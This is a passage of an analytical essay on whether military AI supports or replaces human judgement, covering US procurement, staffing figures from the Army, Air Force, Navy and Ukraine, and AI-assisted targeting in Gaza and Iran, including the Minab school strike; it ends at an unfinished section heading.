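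Lugo and Davis invented two programmes and traced both through the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the department's main process for buying software. One combined images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a person. The other was conventional software for planning fuel-efficient flights. They judged whether the rules gave explicit, partial or no guidance on data, testing, cybersecurity, later updates and human oversight. The flight planner served as a control, since a gap in the guidance that affected both programmes would not be specific to AI.

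The study found that the procurement process provides a workable basis for testing AI and delivering software in small steps. But guidance on human oversight is scattered across supplementary documents, when it should be part of the plans and reviews that a programme has to complete, so each office has to work out how to apply it. One office might specify how long a reviewer needs for each target, while another might ask only for a faster way to produce targets. The study examines written guidance and uses hypothetical programmes, so it shows how buyers could leave out oversight but not how often they do.

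Evidence of actual practice is harder to find. In the SIPRI study *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) looked at efforts to speed up purchasing in Ukraine, the United States and Britain. They reviewed policies, public statements and research, interviewed officials and other experts, and held a closed workshop. They concluded that it "remains difficult to establish" how states apply their commitments on responsible AI in these faster processes. States may be ignoring their commitments, or applying them in documents that outsiders cannot see.

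Goussac and Boulanin think procurement can be both fast and responsible. For example, frequent contact between soldiers and suppliers gives a buyer more chances to ask whether a tool is needed and whether it works. They recommend writing responsible-use principles into the requirements before companies bid, because adding them later is costly. They also want states to publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates and testing protocols. A testable requirement for targeting software might be that reviewers working at a wartime pace catch at least 80 percent of the errors planted by testers. A supplier could fail that test even if its software were fast and mostly accurate.

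The Brennan Center examined contract data and found that Pentagon awards to technology companies specialising in AI have grown exponentially, particularly since 2020. Palantir and Anduril led this growth. Palantir, whose Maven Smart System is the military's main targeting software, is best known for software that helps staff and commanders, while Anduril is best known for autonomous systems that can take over operators' work. Their joint success therefore does not show whether military AI is supporting people or replacing them. The Brennan Center is more concerned about secrecy, and questions whether even the Pentagon has the data it needs to monitor the software's performance, because much of it is proprietary.

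In 2020 and 2021, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University looked for signs of teaming in US research budgets by counting how often entries on autonomy and AI mentioned trust. It found that they rarely did. Trust matters because operators miss a machine's errors when they trust it too much and ignore its good advice when they trust it too little. But a word count is a crude measure, since a project to design better warnings for drone operators might never use the word, and one that did might change nothing. The figures also predate the current generation of AI, so they are mainly useful as history.

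CSET's 2021 report *Harnessed Lightning* examined 343 Chinese military AI contracts from 2020. They show that China was also buying both kinds of AI, autonomous vehicles as well as software for intelligence and command. But published contracts leave out secret purchases and don't show much about how much authority a Chinese officer has to reject a machine's advice. They cannot confirm Robert Work's prediction that authoritarian governments would automate more because they distrust their own people.

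### Anthropic and the limits in its contract

A contract can also restrict how the buyer uses a system. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, insisted on keeping the right to limit use of its models for fully autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. When it rejected the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use", the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk.

Kane and Chaudhry think Anthropic's position implied that the company did not trust the government to use the technology appropriately and lawfully. The Pentagon held that it alone should decide what counts as appropriate use. Kane and Chaudhry think that private companies should not make core decisions about defence policy, but that the Pentagon's claim to be the only judge is weaker when it cannot properly test what it buys.

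The Pentagon has since made itself less dependent on any one supplier. On 1 May it raised the number of frontier AI vendors authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. In June, in a memorandum on AI (NSPM-11), the president ordered an end to contracts with companies that limit what the department can do with their technology. Suppliers now have a commercial reason not to ask for such limits.

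The Pentagon may have rejected the limit because it planned to use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, but a government with no such plans might also refuse to let a supplier decide how it fights. An army would probably object if a rifle maker wanted a say in its rules of engagement, even if it agreed with every rule the company proposed. The comparison is imperfect because a rifle maker can test its product thoroughly before selling it, while a general-purpose AI model can behave unpredictably in a task that its maker never tested. The model's maker may then know more than the buyer about when it is likely to fail.

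Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons would also have failed to address much of the replacement problem, because such a limit, like Directive 3000.09, need not cover software that only advises people. US Central Command, for example, used Claude through Maven to generate and rank targets in the 2026 war with Iran.

### Does hardware spending show who decides?

A defender of the Pentagon could reply that none of these sums shows who makes the decisions, because hardware costs much more than human judgement. If a headquarters needed 200 people to review its targets properly, at $150,000 each per year, they would cost $30 million a year, less than 0.2 percent of the $16.9 billion request for uncrewed systems. Most of their salaries would also appear elsewhere in the budget. The Senate bill provides $202.9 billion for military pay and benefits, nearly four times the full request for the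 Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

Spending totals alone do not prove that the Pentagon values machines more than informed commanders. Even if it spent far more on drones than on software for staff, the reason might only be that software costs less to copy than drones cost to build.

If careful review costs so little, a department seeking $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare cannot plausibly blame a lack of money for neglecting it. Halving the staff of an independent testing office probably saved a tiny fraction of that sum. Small decisions like this one are better evidence of the department's priorities than budget totals are, because hardware prices did not force the department to make them.

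A system's design can also determine in advance who is able to decide. If a drone has no data link after launch, its operator cannot call it off, whatever the policy requires. If a targeting program keeps no record of why it proposed a building, a reviewer has little to check. Buyers can prevent both problems cheaply when they write the requirements, but fixing thousands of finished drones would cost far more.

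The Pentagon is trying to buy uncrewed weapons, defences against them and software for staff, and many of the uncrewed weapons may still need a pilot. The public record therefore does not support the claim that it talks about teaming people with machines while buying only replacements. However, efforts to check whether people can correct the machines have not kept up with the speed of adoption. To measure this directly, Kane and Chaudhry propose independent experiments on how closely operators scrutinise a model's output at a wartime pace, repeated for each new version of the model.

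## Whether fewer people are needed

If AI replaces people, armed forces should be able to do the same work with fewer of them. Headcounts are easier to obtain than evidence about anyone's judgement, but a machine that saves labour does not always shrink the workforce. The number of people a task needs is roughly:

*people* = *output* × *hours per item* ÷ *hours each person works*

Suppose a cell of analysts checks 100 sites a day, each check takes two hours, and each analyst works ten hours. The cell needs 20 analysts. If software cuts a check to 12 minutes, two analysts can do the same work, or all 20 can check 1,000 sites. An armed force at war will often prefer the second option. In the first 24 hours of the Iran war, for example, Maven helped the US strike over 1,000 targets, ten times what was possible before, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

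"Fewer people" can also mean fewer people in danger, which is possible even if the total workforce grows. Headcounts don't show who makes the decisions, because even a fully staffed cell may be giving only nominal approval.

### Twenty people against two thousand

The best-known staffing figure comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed its version of the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a CSET study (Probasco, 2024), reported that the corps had matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's "time-critical targeting cell", which has a reputation as the most efficient in US military history. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, while the 2003 cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

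Taken literally, that is a 99 percent cut. Probasco's team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. But she cites no source for the 2,000 and does not define "match", which could mean handling as many targets a day, taking as little time from detection to strike, or making as few mistakes.

The figure of 2,000 people may describe a much larger organisation than a cell. The entire Combined Air Operations Center had 1,966 people on 21 March 2003, up from 672 before the war, according to the U.S. Air Force's statistical summary *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003). Orban's *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility* describes the targeting cell as one part of that centre. The centre ran an air campaign of 41,404 sorties in 30 days, including refuelling, airspace control and transport. Over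 the same period, aircraft flew 156 missions against what the Air Force called time-sensitive targets (leaders, terrorists and weapons of mass destruction) and 686 against other mobile or important targets, for which the centre used the same tools. Together, these averaged about 28 missions a day.

Probasco does not say whether her figure is for the whole centre. If it is, she is comparing one cell with a headquarters that had many other jobs. That would make some sense, since the 2003 cell could not have struck anything without the people who supplied it with aircraft, fuel and intelligence, but then the corps's 20 should include their supporters too. At least 21 software and AI companies helped develop Maven for the exercises, and some of their engineers worked beside the soldiers in training and on deployments abroad.

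The conditions also differed. Scarlet Dragon exercises begin with simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets. The 2003 cell worked in a real war, where its staff had to consider who might live next to a target.

Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led Maven's development at the corps, made a more modest claim. He told a podcast that Maven let staff plan an operation the size of the Iraq War with a tenth of the manpower, according to Hvylya's *Palantir's Maven System Plans Iraq-Scale Operations With a Fraction of the Staff*, which relays a report in The Economist. A tenth of 2,000 is 200, ten times the size of the corps's cell. Planning a war and handling urgent targets are different tasks, and O'Callaghan said the software had improved since, so both claims could be right, but neither is an independent measurement.

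Maven could plausibly save a lot of labour. Before it, Army staff who coordinate artillery and air strikes had no easy access to satellite images, and they collected data, matched munitions to targets and sought permission by hand. Maven highlights images for analysts to review, then sends each request to the commander, to the firing unit and back to the analysts who assess the damage. Much of the labour it saves is probably relaying and retyping, which needs little judgement, and ordinary workflow software without AI might have saved some of it.

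The soldiers also kept some control. They switched off algorithms when they noticed accuracy falling, and they worked with developers to improve one that changes in the weather had degraded. Such checks could become harder at the pace the Army wants. Probasco reports that Army leaders want firing units to make 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people divided them evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

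The comparison does not show that anyone lost a post. The two cells worked 20 years apart, in different parts of the armed forces. The air operations centre nearly tripled its staff for the 2003 war, so the saving might mainly be that a headquarters would have to bring in fewer people for the next war.

### The crews behind uncrewed aircraft

Predator and Reaper drones carry no crew, but they still need many people on the ground. The US Air Force calls it a myth that they need less manpower. According to Creech Air Force Base's *Top 10 RPA myths busted*, nearly 200 airmen work on each round-the-clock patrol. The Air Force Reserve Command says they come from more than 30 career fields and include pilots, sensor operators, maintainers, intelligence staff and weather forecasters.

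Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force had gone from 33 simultaneous patrols in 2009 to its goal of 65, with roughly 180 airmen per patrol. At that rate, the patrols would have needed about 5,900 people in 2009 and 11,700 when the Air Force reached its goal. A colonel at the Pentagon said there was "no lessening in the demand", even though the US was about to withdraw most of its troops from Afghanistan.

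These figures are for patrols, each of which keeps one drone in the air all day, every day, using several aircraft and several shifts of crew. Crewed aircraft also need maintainers and forecasters, and none of these sources gives the number of people needed to provide the same coverage with crewed aircraft, so the figures do not show that drones need more people. They do show that most of the work remains after the pilot is taken out of the aircraft and out of danger.

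Most of the people needed for a patrol by the Global Hawk, a surveillance drone larger than the Predator and Reaper, analyse images. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* gives about 260 people per patrol, including some 160 imagery analysts, compared with about 170 people in total for a Predator or Reaper patrol. An Air Force spokesman cautioned against comparing the two because the aircraft provide different kinds of surveillance. The breakdown suggests that AI could save labour on image analysis. If software halved that work, a Global Hawk patrol would need about 180 people. The Air Force could also keep all 260 and examine more pictures, and its demand for patrols suggests that it might.

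### Navy ships that had to grow

In 2001 the US Navy began "optimal manning", an initiative to cut ships' crews, partly by replacing some sailors with automated systems. By 2009 crews on cruisers and destroyers had shrunk by about 16 percent, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. A year later the Navy concluded that the initiative had made its ships less ready for operations, and it began to restore the crews. GAO's *Navy Force Structure* (2017) found that higher maintenance costs had offset the savings on personnel. Navy officials attributed the higher maintenance costs to smaller crews, longer deployments and other factors, and GAO did not isolate the effect of each.

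The Navy had also underestimated how much its sailors were working. In GAO's *The Size and Composition of Navy Ship Crews* (2017), John Pendleton, who led the audit, explains that the Navy calculates a ship's crew size from its total workload, assuming that each sailor works 70 hours a week at sea. An internal Navy study found in 2014 that sailors were actually working about 90. Training and administration brought their time on duty to 108 hours.

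The same formula shows how much this can distort a headcount. On a ship with 300 sailors who each work 90 hours a week, the crew does 27,000 hours of work. At 70 hours each, that work would take about 386 people. A 22 percent cut in crew that is credited to automation may therefore only mean that the remaining sailors work longer hours and are more tired.

When the Navy later corrected its assumptions, the required crews of two existing classes went up. Two newer classes designed for small crews also needed more people than planned. The table combines these results with figures from GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship and Frigate* (2016) and *Navy Shipbuilding*.

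| Ship class | Change in planned or required crew | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Littoral Combat Ship | From 55–60 to 70 | 17–27% |
| Ford-class aircraft carrier | From 4,476 to 4,656–4,758 | 4–6% |
| DDG 51 destroyer | 32 more sailors | About 10% |
| LPD 17 amphibious transport | 23 more sailors | About 6% |

*Navy Shipbuilding* reports that cost estimators for the new designs accepted the shipbuilding offices' unverified assumptions about crew size. The automated systems turned out to be less reliable than planned, and the Navy added sailors back to the crews.

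But automation did save some labour. Even the highest crew estimate for the Ford class is 442 people below the previous class's 5,200, about 60 percent of the saving the Navy first expected. That estimate assumes that every post is filled, but the Navy normally plans for 95 percent to be filled, so it might have to add at least 200 posts. The expected annual cost of running a Ford-class carrier, in constant 2000 dollars, rose from $278 million to $391 million, still well below the $490 million for its predecessor.

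These ships are imperfect evidence about AI, because most of the trouble came from equipment that broke down at sea, and targeting software does not physically wear out. But planners could easily repeat the mistake of counting the work that machines would take over while underestimating the work of keeping them running. Pendleton said that crews tend to grow as the Navy gets to know a new ship. The 18th Airborne's cell of 20 was also an early figure for a new system, and it came from an exercise programme with the developers present.

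### Britain's 20-40-40 plan

Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 proposed a "20-40-40" mix for the British Army. Crewed platforms such as tanks would make up 20 percent. They would control another 40 percent, made up of reusable uncrewed systems such as drones. The last 40 percent would be expendable, including shells, rockets, missiles and one-way attack drones.

The percentages describe equipment, not soldiers, so they don't mean that four-fifths of the army would be automated. The expendable share also includes shells and missiles, which have never had crews. If the percentages refer to the number of items, each crewed vehicle would have two reusable machines to control. If its existing crew can direct both, the army gets more firepower from the same people, but if each machine needs its own pilot and mechanic, the army will need more people per crewed vehicle than it has now.

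The review kept a minimum of 73,000 regular soldiers rather than proposing a smaller army, and the government said it hoped to reach 76,000 in the next parliament. Britain's stated plan is therefore to change what soldiers do and keep more of them away from the most dangerous positions. How many decisions soldiers would leave to the machines depends on the software, which the ratio does not specify.

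### Ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine is further along in practice. Its brigades use ground robots to carry ammunition and food to frontline positions and bring back the wounded, along routes where Russian drones hunt for vehicles. Some also attack with them. In December 2024 the Khartiia brigade said it had assaulted Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with only ground robots and aerial drones. In July 2025 the 3rd Assault Brigade said Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and robots with no Ukrainian infantry present. Both accounts come from the brigades, which have reason to publicise their successes.

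In these operations, machines replaced people at the point of contact with the enemy, but people still operated the machines. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, reports that every uncrewed system in the war still needs at least one human pilot, and often a crew. A robot with its own driver keeps the soldier who would otherwise have carried the ammunition out of danger, but it doesn't by itself reduce the number of soldiers the brigade needs.

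Demand for drone pilots has grown greatly. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 of them in 2025 and was still recruiting, even though autonomous technology had become easier to get. Steckler argues that this is because people still outperform the available autonomous systems. Soldiers told him that the pilot of a first-person-view drone, which is steered through its onboard camera, needs about three months to become even minimally effective. One analyst attributed at least 80 percent of a mission's success to the pilot's skill.

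This could change quickly if one pilot could reliably direct ten drones. Steckler reports that swarms of drones that coordinate with each other still operate under at least one pilot's control, and that in January 2026 the head of one Ukrainian autonomy company called the state of such swarms "overstated". He expects successful autonomy to reduce the number of operators per machine but increase the need for engineers, maintainers, mission planners and commanders who know how to use it. Goldfarb and Lindsay predicted much the same from economic theory.

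### How far US units have reorganised

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, interviewed people in the Pentagon, the defence industry and universities, as well as members of Ukraine's armed forces, and found little sign that AI has given US units smaller staffs, new jobs or new instructions on how to fight. These changes should have appeared by now if AI were taking over soldiers' work. US military AI still consists mostly of narrow tools that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. These tools have made strikes faster and more numerous without changing how US forces fight.

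Drones have had a similarly limited effect on organisation. The Replicator initiative gave units new machines but no new doctrine for using them. The Army's new robotics technicians will serve at brigade level or above, several levels of command away from most of the soldiers who would use the machines. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command may change this.

Steckler saw one attempt at reorganisation from the inside. In Iraq in 2006, the Army paired drones with Apache attack helicopters, and the brigade's commander said that up to 95 percent of missions succeeded, compared with 80 percent when the aircraft worked alone. Robert Work later promoted this kind of combat teaming. From 2014 the Army put Apaches and Shadow surveillance drones under one command, mainly to fill the gap left by a retiring scout helicopter, so drones took over part of a crewed aircraft's job.

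The pairing went badly. The Shadow took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in weather that the Apaches could handle. It removed scout crews from danger, but it gave more work to the Apache crews, who already had more than enough to do and now had to sort out technical problems with the link. Some units left their Shadows at home when they deployed. The Army kept the programme until 2025, and in 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing.

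Steckler blames a culture that rewards persistence over candour. That may be fair, but the Shadow was also an old drone in a role it wasn't designed for, so its failure is weak evidence of what a modern autonomous aircraft could do.

### Cuts to posts

The Pentagon has cut jobs, but mostly without citing AI. It lost roughly 8 percent of its civilian workforce in 2025, which Steckler attributes to deliberate reductions. Steckler also worries about the knowledge that left with those people. If the remaining staff now use AI to cope, the cuts may have caused the automation.

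Defense Secretary Hegseth's April 2025 memorandum to the Army comes closer to replacement. It ordered the Army to reduce its crewed attack helicopter units and supplement them with swarms of cheap drones. It also told the Army to merge some headquarters and to introduce AI-driven command and control in division, corps and theatre headquarters by 2027. Later that year the Army planned to cut about 6,500 of its roughly 30,000 active-duty aviation posts over two years.

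That is more than a fifth of the aviation workforce, and it is the clearest case in which an armed force has cut posts while expecting uncrewed machines to do some of the work. The net saving is uncertain because the drones will also need operators and mechanics, who may serve in infantry or artillery units and so would not appear in the aviation figures.

It is harder to find clear public examples of militaries cutting analysts or planners because AI now does their work. The order to merge headquarters may become an example if the new command software lets the Army leave staff positions empty. But headquarters have other reasons to shrink. In Ukraine, large command posts are easy targets for missiles, so reducing their staff also makes them safer.

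Headcounts are least informative about the people who authorise force, because there are few of them. A corps has one commander whether that commander studies ten targets a day or approves a thousand. Approval time may be a better indicator. Pilots told Steckler that they waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. The delay varied with how restrictive the rules were, so commanders can change it without adding or removing posts.

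## AI in choosing targets: Gaza and Iran

In Gaza from October 2023 and in Iran from February 2026, people formally approved strikes that software had helped propose. Israel and the United States say this kept humans in charge. Critics say much of the approval was nominal, because the people giving it had too little time or information to refuse.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's military had two main systems for proposing targets in Gaza. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposed buildings and other sites, and Lavender proposed people. An essay from the Hoover Institution groups the Gospel with other target-recognition software, which searches large amounts of data for the few items that matter. The Gospel recommends sites to an analyst. According to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*, an earlier press investigation found that the Gospel generated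 targets "almost automatically", and a former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory".

Aviv Kochavi, who led Israel's armed forces until January 2023, said in an interview that year that analysts used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza. During the fighting of May 2021, he said, the system produced 100 a day, and the military attacked half of them. People may have examined and rejected the other half, or the air force may have run out of time or aircraft.

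The fullest account of Lavender comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham, whose article *Lavender* (2024) draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said the system took in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Engineers first gave it data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software learned which features those people shared, such as belonging to a messaging group with a known militant or changing phones often, and looked for them in everyone else. It then gave almost every resident a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to an armed wing.

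Someone has to choose the cut-off score above which the military treats a person as a militant. Lowering it adds people whom the software rates as less likely to be militants than those already on the list. A third system, Where's Daddy?, tracked people whom Lavender had marked and alerted the military when they came home, often to their families.

### Twenty seconds

The officers told +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call that in the first weeks of the war the army relied almost completely on Lavender, software that marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. After intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred marks and found about 90 percent correct, the army gave officers blanket approval to adopt the lists. It did not require them to check why the software had chosen someone or to read the underlying intelligence.

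One officer told Abraham that he and his colleagues often served only as a "rubber stamp". They typically spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was male. The armed wings have no women in them, so this check could identify a woman listed by mistake, but not a wrongly marked man.

At 20 seconds per name, 20 people could review all 37,000 names in one 12-hour shift. If the sample's error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it were not militants.

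Even fairly accurate software can have an error rate of 10 percent. If Gaza had a million adults, of whom 35,000 were militants, software that wrongly marked 3,700 of the other 965,000 would still be right about more than 99 percent of the civilians. When software screens a whole population for a small group, even a tiny share of mistakes can affect thousands of people, so the quality of the human check matters a great deal.

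The Israeli military denied the central claims in a statement to the Guardian, saying it did not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the definitions in international law and the military's own directives.

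Part of this disagreement could arise because the military was describing what its directives require, while the officers were describing what they did in the early weeks. But the officers also said that the army itself had approved the shortcut, which contradicts the military's statement. Their testimony is more credible because it is specific and some of it reflects badly on them, but six anonymous accounts can't establish how every unit worked. The Guardian's coverage is not independent confirmation, since +972 had shared the officers' accounts with it (Fortune, 2024).

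In December 2024 a soldier told The Washington Post that the Israeli military had relaxed its requirement that humans corroborate Lavender's predictions when the war began, and that some troops had attacked people without any corroboration. The military replied that its AI tools had made targeting more accurate. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that a classified Israeli database listed 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of that May, when Gaza's health authorities had counted about 53,000 deaths. The military disputed the figures. Even if accurate, they are weak evidence of Lavender's error rate, because a bomb that kills a correctly identified militant at home may also kill his family.

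Human choices explain many of those deaths. Abraham's sources said that in the early weeks commanders accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each low-ranking militant, a claim the military also denied. If the sources are right, people set a very permissive policy and used software to find enough men to apply it to. Better software would have marked fewer men wrongly, but it would not have reduced the number of relatives killed alongside the men it marked correctly.

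According to the officers, the military previously reserved such strikes for a few dozen senior figures. An officer had to gather and cross-check evidence that the person was a senior militant, then find out where he lived and when he was there. If the testimony is accurate, Lavender replaced the staff who used to identify targets, at least for low-ranking suspects in the first weeks. One reviewer told Abraham that he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Reviewers had the formal authority to reject a name, but they had neither the time nor the information to find a reason to do so.

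If the military's account is accurate, the same software supported analysts who still made their own judgments. The evidence favours the officers' account for that period and that class of target. The evidence for their account is much weaker for the Gospel, for later stages of the war and for senior commanders, on whom analysts seem to have kept spending more time.

The military also wanted to speed up approval. In 2021 the commander of its signals intelligence unit, 8200, published *The Human-Machine Team* under a pen name. Abraham reports that the book described people as a "bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. Although the book used the language of teaming, calling human approval a bottleneck implies that the people who give it should be hurried or bypassed.

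### Maven and Claude in the war on Iran

The US military used the Maven Smart System to plan strikes in the war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes Maven as a single program in which staff plan strikes by clicking and dragging, doing in minutes what used to take hours or days. Maven can suggest possible targets and help rank the ways of hitting them, down to fuel and munitions. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon had relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons.

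Some press reports said that Anthropic's Claude, the language model inside Maven, helped generate and rank targets. Albergotti's sources said it had a smaller role, quickly scanning relevant documents and feeding summaries into Maven. They also said that the models were a long way from being able to make targeting decisions. The summaries may well have helped analysts who could not have read everything. But an analyst who reads only a summary cannot tell what it omits, so even in this smaller role the model could influence a decision.

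The pace of the strikes is better documented. O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, declared under oath that the US military had used AI to deploy over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. Schogol (2026) confirmed in *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that the declaration is authentic.

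Many people worked in parallel on the thousand strikes in a day, and planners had chosen many of the targets long before, so the average of one strike every 86 seconds was not the time anyone had to consider a target. Former military leaders told Albergotti that Central Command keeps a list of fixed sites in Iran that the US has compiled over decades and military lawyers scrutinise. Reviewers look at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The number of reviewers is not public, so the strike rate alone does not show that approval was a formality.

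The type of target also matters. According to Albergotti, the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, where there is no old file to consult and less time to check. People had already identified the fixed sites, so Maven's main contribution there may have been to speed up the planning of attacks.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in March that AI tools helped leaders to "cut through the noise" and decide faster than the enemy could react. He also said that people kept the final decision on targets, according to Newswav's *Concerns raised over US military ‘using AI’ in Iran war*. By July, with the war still under way, Cooper was telling the White House that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted, sources told Axios. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had mistaken speed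 and scale for military victory. This fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's distinction between prediction and judgement, because software had made targets easier to find but people still had to judge whether hitting them would achieve anything.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. The best public account combines press reports on the Pentagon's preliminary inquiry with video, satellite images and interviews. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* brings much of this material together.

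Between 170 and 264 pupils were in the building, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. Three missiles struck the compound in quick succession. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room and phoned parents to collect them. The second missile hit that room. Counts of the dead range from 156, according to O'Connor, to 182, according to Iranian state media, and in every count most of the dead were children.

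On 7 March President Trump blamed Iran for the strike on the school without giving evidence, ProPublica reported. The next day the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking beside the school. The United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that the preliminary inquiry had found the US responsible. A US official later told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit.

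The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Between 2013 and 2016 it was fenced off, its watchtowers were removed and three public entrances were opened. A sports field was added on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. These changes were visible in satellite images, and the school had had an online presence for years. But the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still labelled the building as part of the base, and officers at Central Command reportedly used that label to set the coordinates without checking it against newer images.

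The New York Times reported that when data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) is old, intelligence officers are supposed to verify a target with imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA). Under American targeting doctrine, staff should also validate a label from a database before accepting it. Nobody had updated the file, possibly because Iran's navy had not been a priority for DIA, which concentrated on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China.

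More failures have since come to light. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a press investigation that found flaws in DIA's target databases. The investigation also found that the military had missed a note identifying the site as a school. In July, the television station KEYT carried a report quoting an official who said investigators had delivered findings to Central Command in April. The command wanted further study because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

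### What part did AI play?

The US was using Maven in the campaign that hit the school. No published finding shows that Maven or Claude proposed this building as a target, confirmed it as one or influenced the decision to strike it. The table sets out the main explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| The data was out of date | The preliminary inquiry; satellite images of the converted building | Strong |
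| People failed to verify the target | The rule on checking old data; reports that officers used the label unchecked; the missed note | Strong, though who failed, and why, is not public |
| AI passed on the old label and made it look reliable | Maven was in use and may have drawn on DIA's labels | Possible; investigators looked into it, and officials called it unlikely |
| The pace of the campaign squeezed out the check | Reports that blame the fast opening phase for the missing verification | Plausible, but nobody has shown it |
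| Central Command had too few people working on civilian harm | Senator Mark Kelly's understanding that its team had gone from ten people to one | The effect on this strike is unknown |

Albergotti argues that human error caused the strike, because people compiled the list and overlooked the new walls and the separate entrance. His sources said that a reviewer who noticed an anomaly would normally have asked for computer vision software to compare old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. An internet search could also have revealed the school. On this account, the strike happened because the military used too little automation to check its targets. The Washington Post (2026), which spoke to more than a dozen people in the US and Israel, also attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error.

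Armed forces made mistakes like this before they had modern AI. In 1999 the US bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly after relying on an outdated map.

Just Security raises the possibility that software made an old error worse. If Maven took in DIA's labels with no step to verify them, it did not create the mistake but may have made the labels look more carefully analysed than they were. An analyst might look harder at an entry in a ten-year-old file than at the same entry on a modern display beside a recommended weapon. This is a reasonable worry about such systems, but it is still conjecture as an explanation of Minab. The media reports that O'Connor summarises in November go further, citing over-reliance on AI along with outdated intelligence and ignored warnings, but they rest on officials' accounts of an inquiry that the public cannot read.

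The pace of the operation links the human explanation to the technical one. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* reports that the failure to verify the target again was attributed to the fast-moving early phase of the operation. If AI made it possible to attack 1,000 targets in a day and the number of people checking them did not grow, AI could have contributed to the strike without processing the school's file. But the US chose when to start the war, and the school was a fixed site hit on the first morning, so planners could have had another week. Any shortage of time was therefore the result of a decision by commanders, not of the enemy's actions or the software.

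### Who could have changed the result?

Maven changed little for operators in the Minab strike. Long before targeting software included language models, operators were launching Tomahawks at coordinates that other people had chosen.

Maven supports staff if they use the time it saves on clerical work to check targets. At Minab they apparently did not check, though they had the authority to take the building off the list and about ten years in which to do so, and a search would have found the information they needed. This looks like a failure by people who were still responsible for checking, rather than a case of a machine replacing them. That judgement would change if the investigation showed that Maven had presented the target as already verified, or that reviewers had so many targets that they could only approve them without checking.

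The commander who approved the strike had the authority to refuse it but, as far as anyone knows, no reason to. Under US doctrine a military lawyer also reviews targets, but Just Security points out that a legal review based on the DIA's label would not have exposed the error. Several layers of approval offer less protection than they seem to if they all depend on one record. Three reviewers who each independently catch 80 percent of errors would together miss only 8 in 1,000. If the errors are in a shared database and none of the reviewers checks other sources, they can miss all 1,000. This can happen without AI, but it is a reason to worry about a system that puts everything on one screen.

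It is also unclear whether anyone could have stopped the second and third missiles. If planners had programmed all three in advance and no one reassessed the strike in between, approving the first missile meant approving all three.

Lawyers disagree about the legal consequences for the people involved. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of the intent or recklessness that a war crime requires. Just Security argues that a war crimes prosecution is unlikely to succeed on the known facts and that dereliction of duty, an offence under US military law, is a more realistic charge. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of the outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. All three look for human responsibility, and the evidence so far supports that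 approach.

### What the secrecy hides

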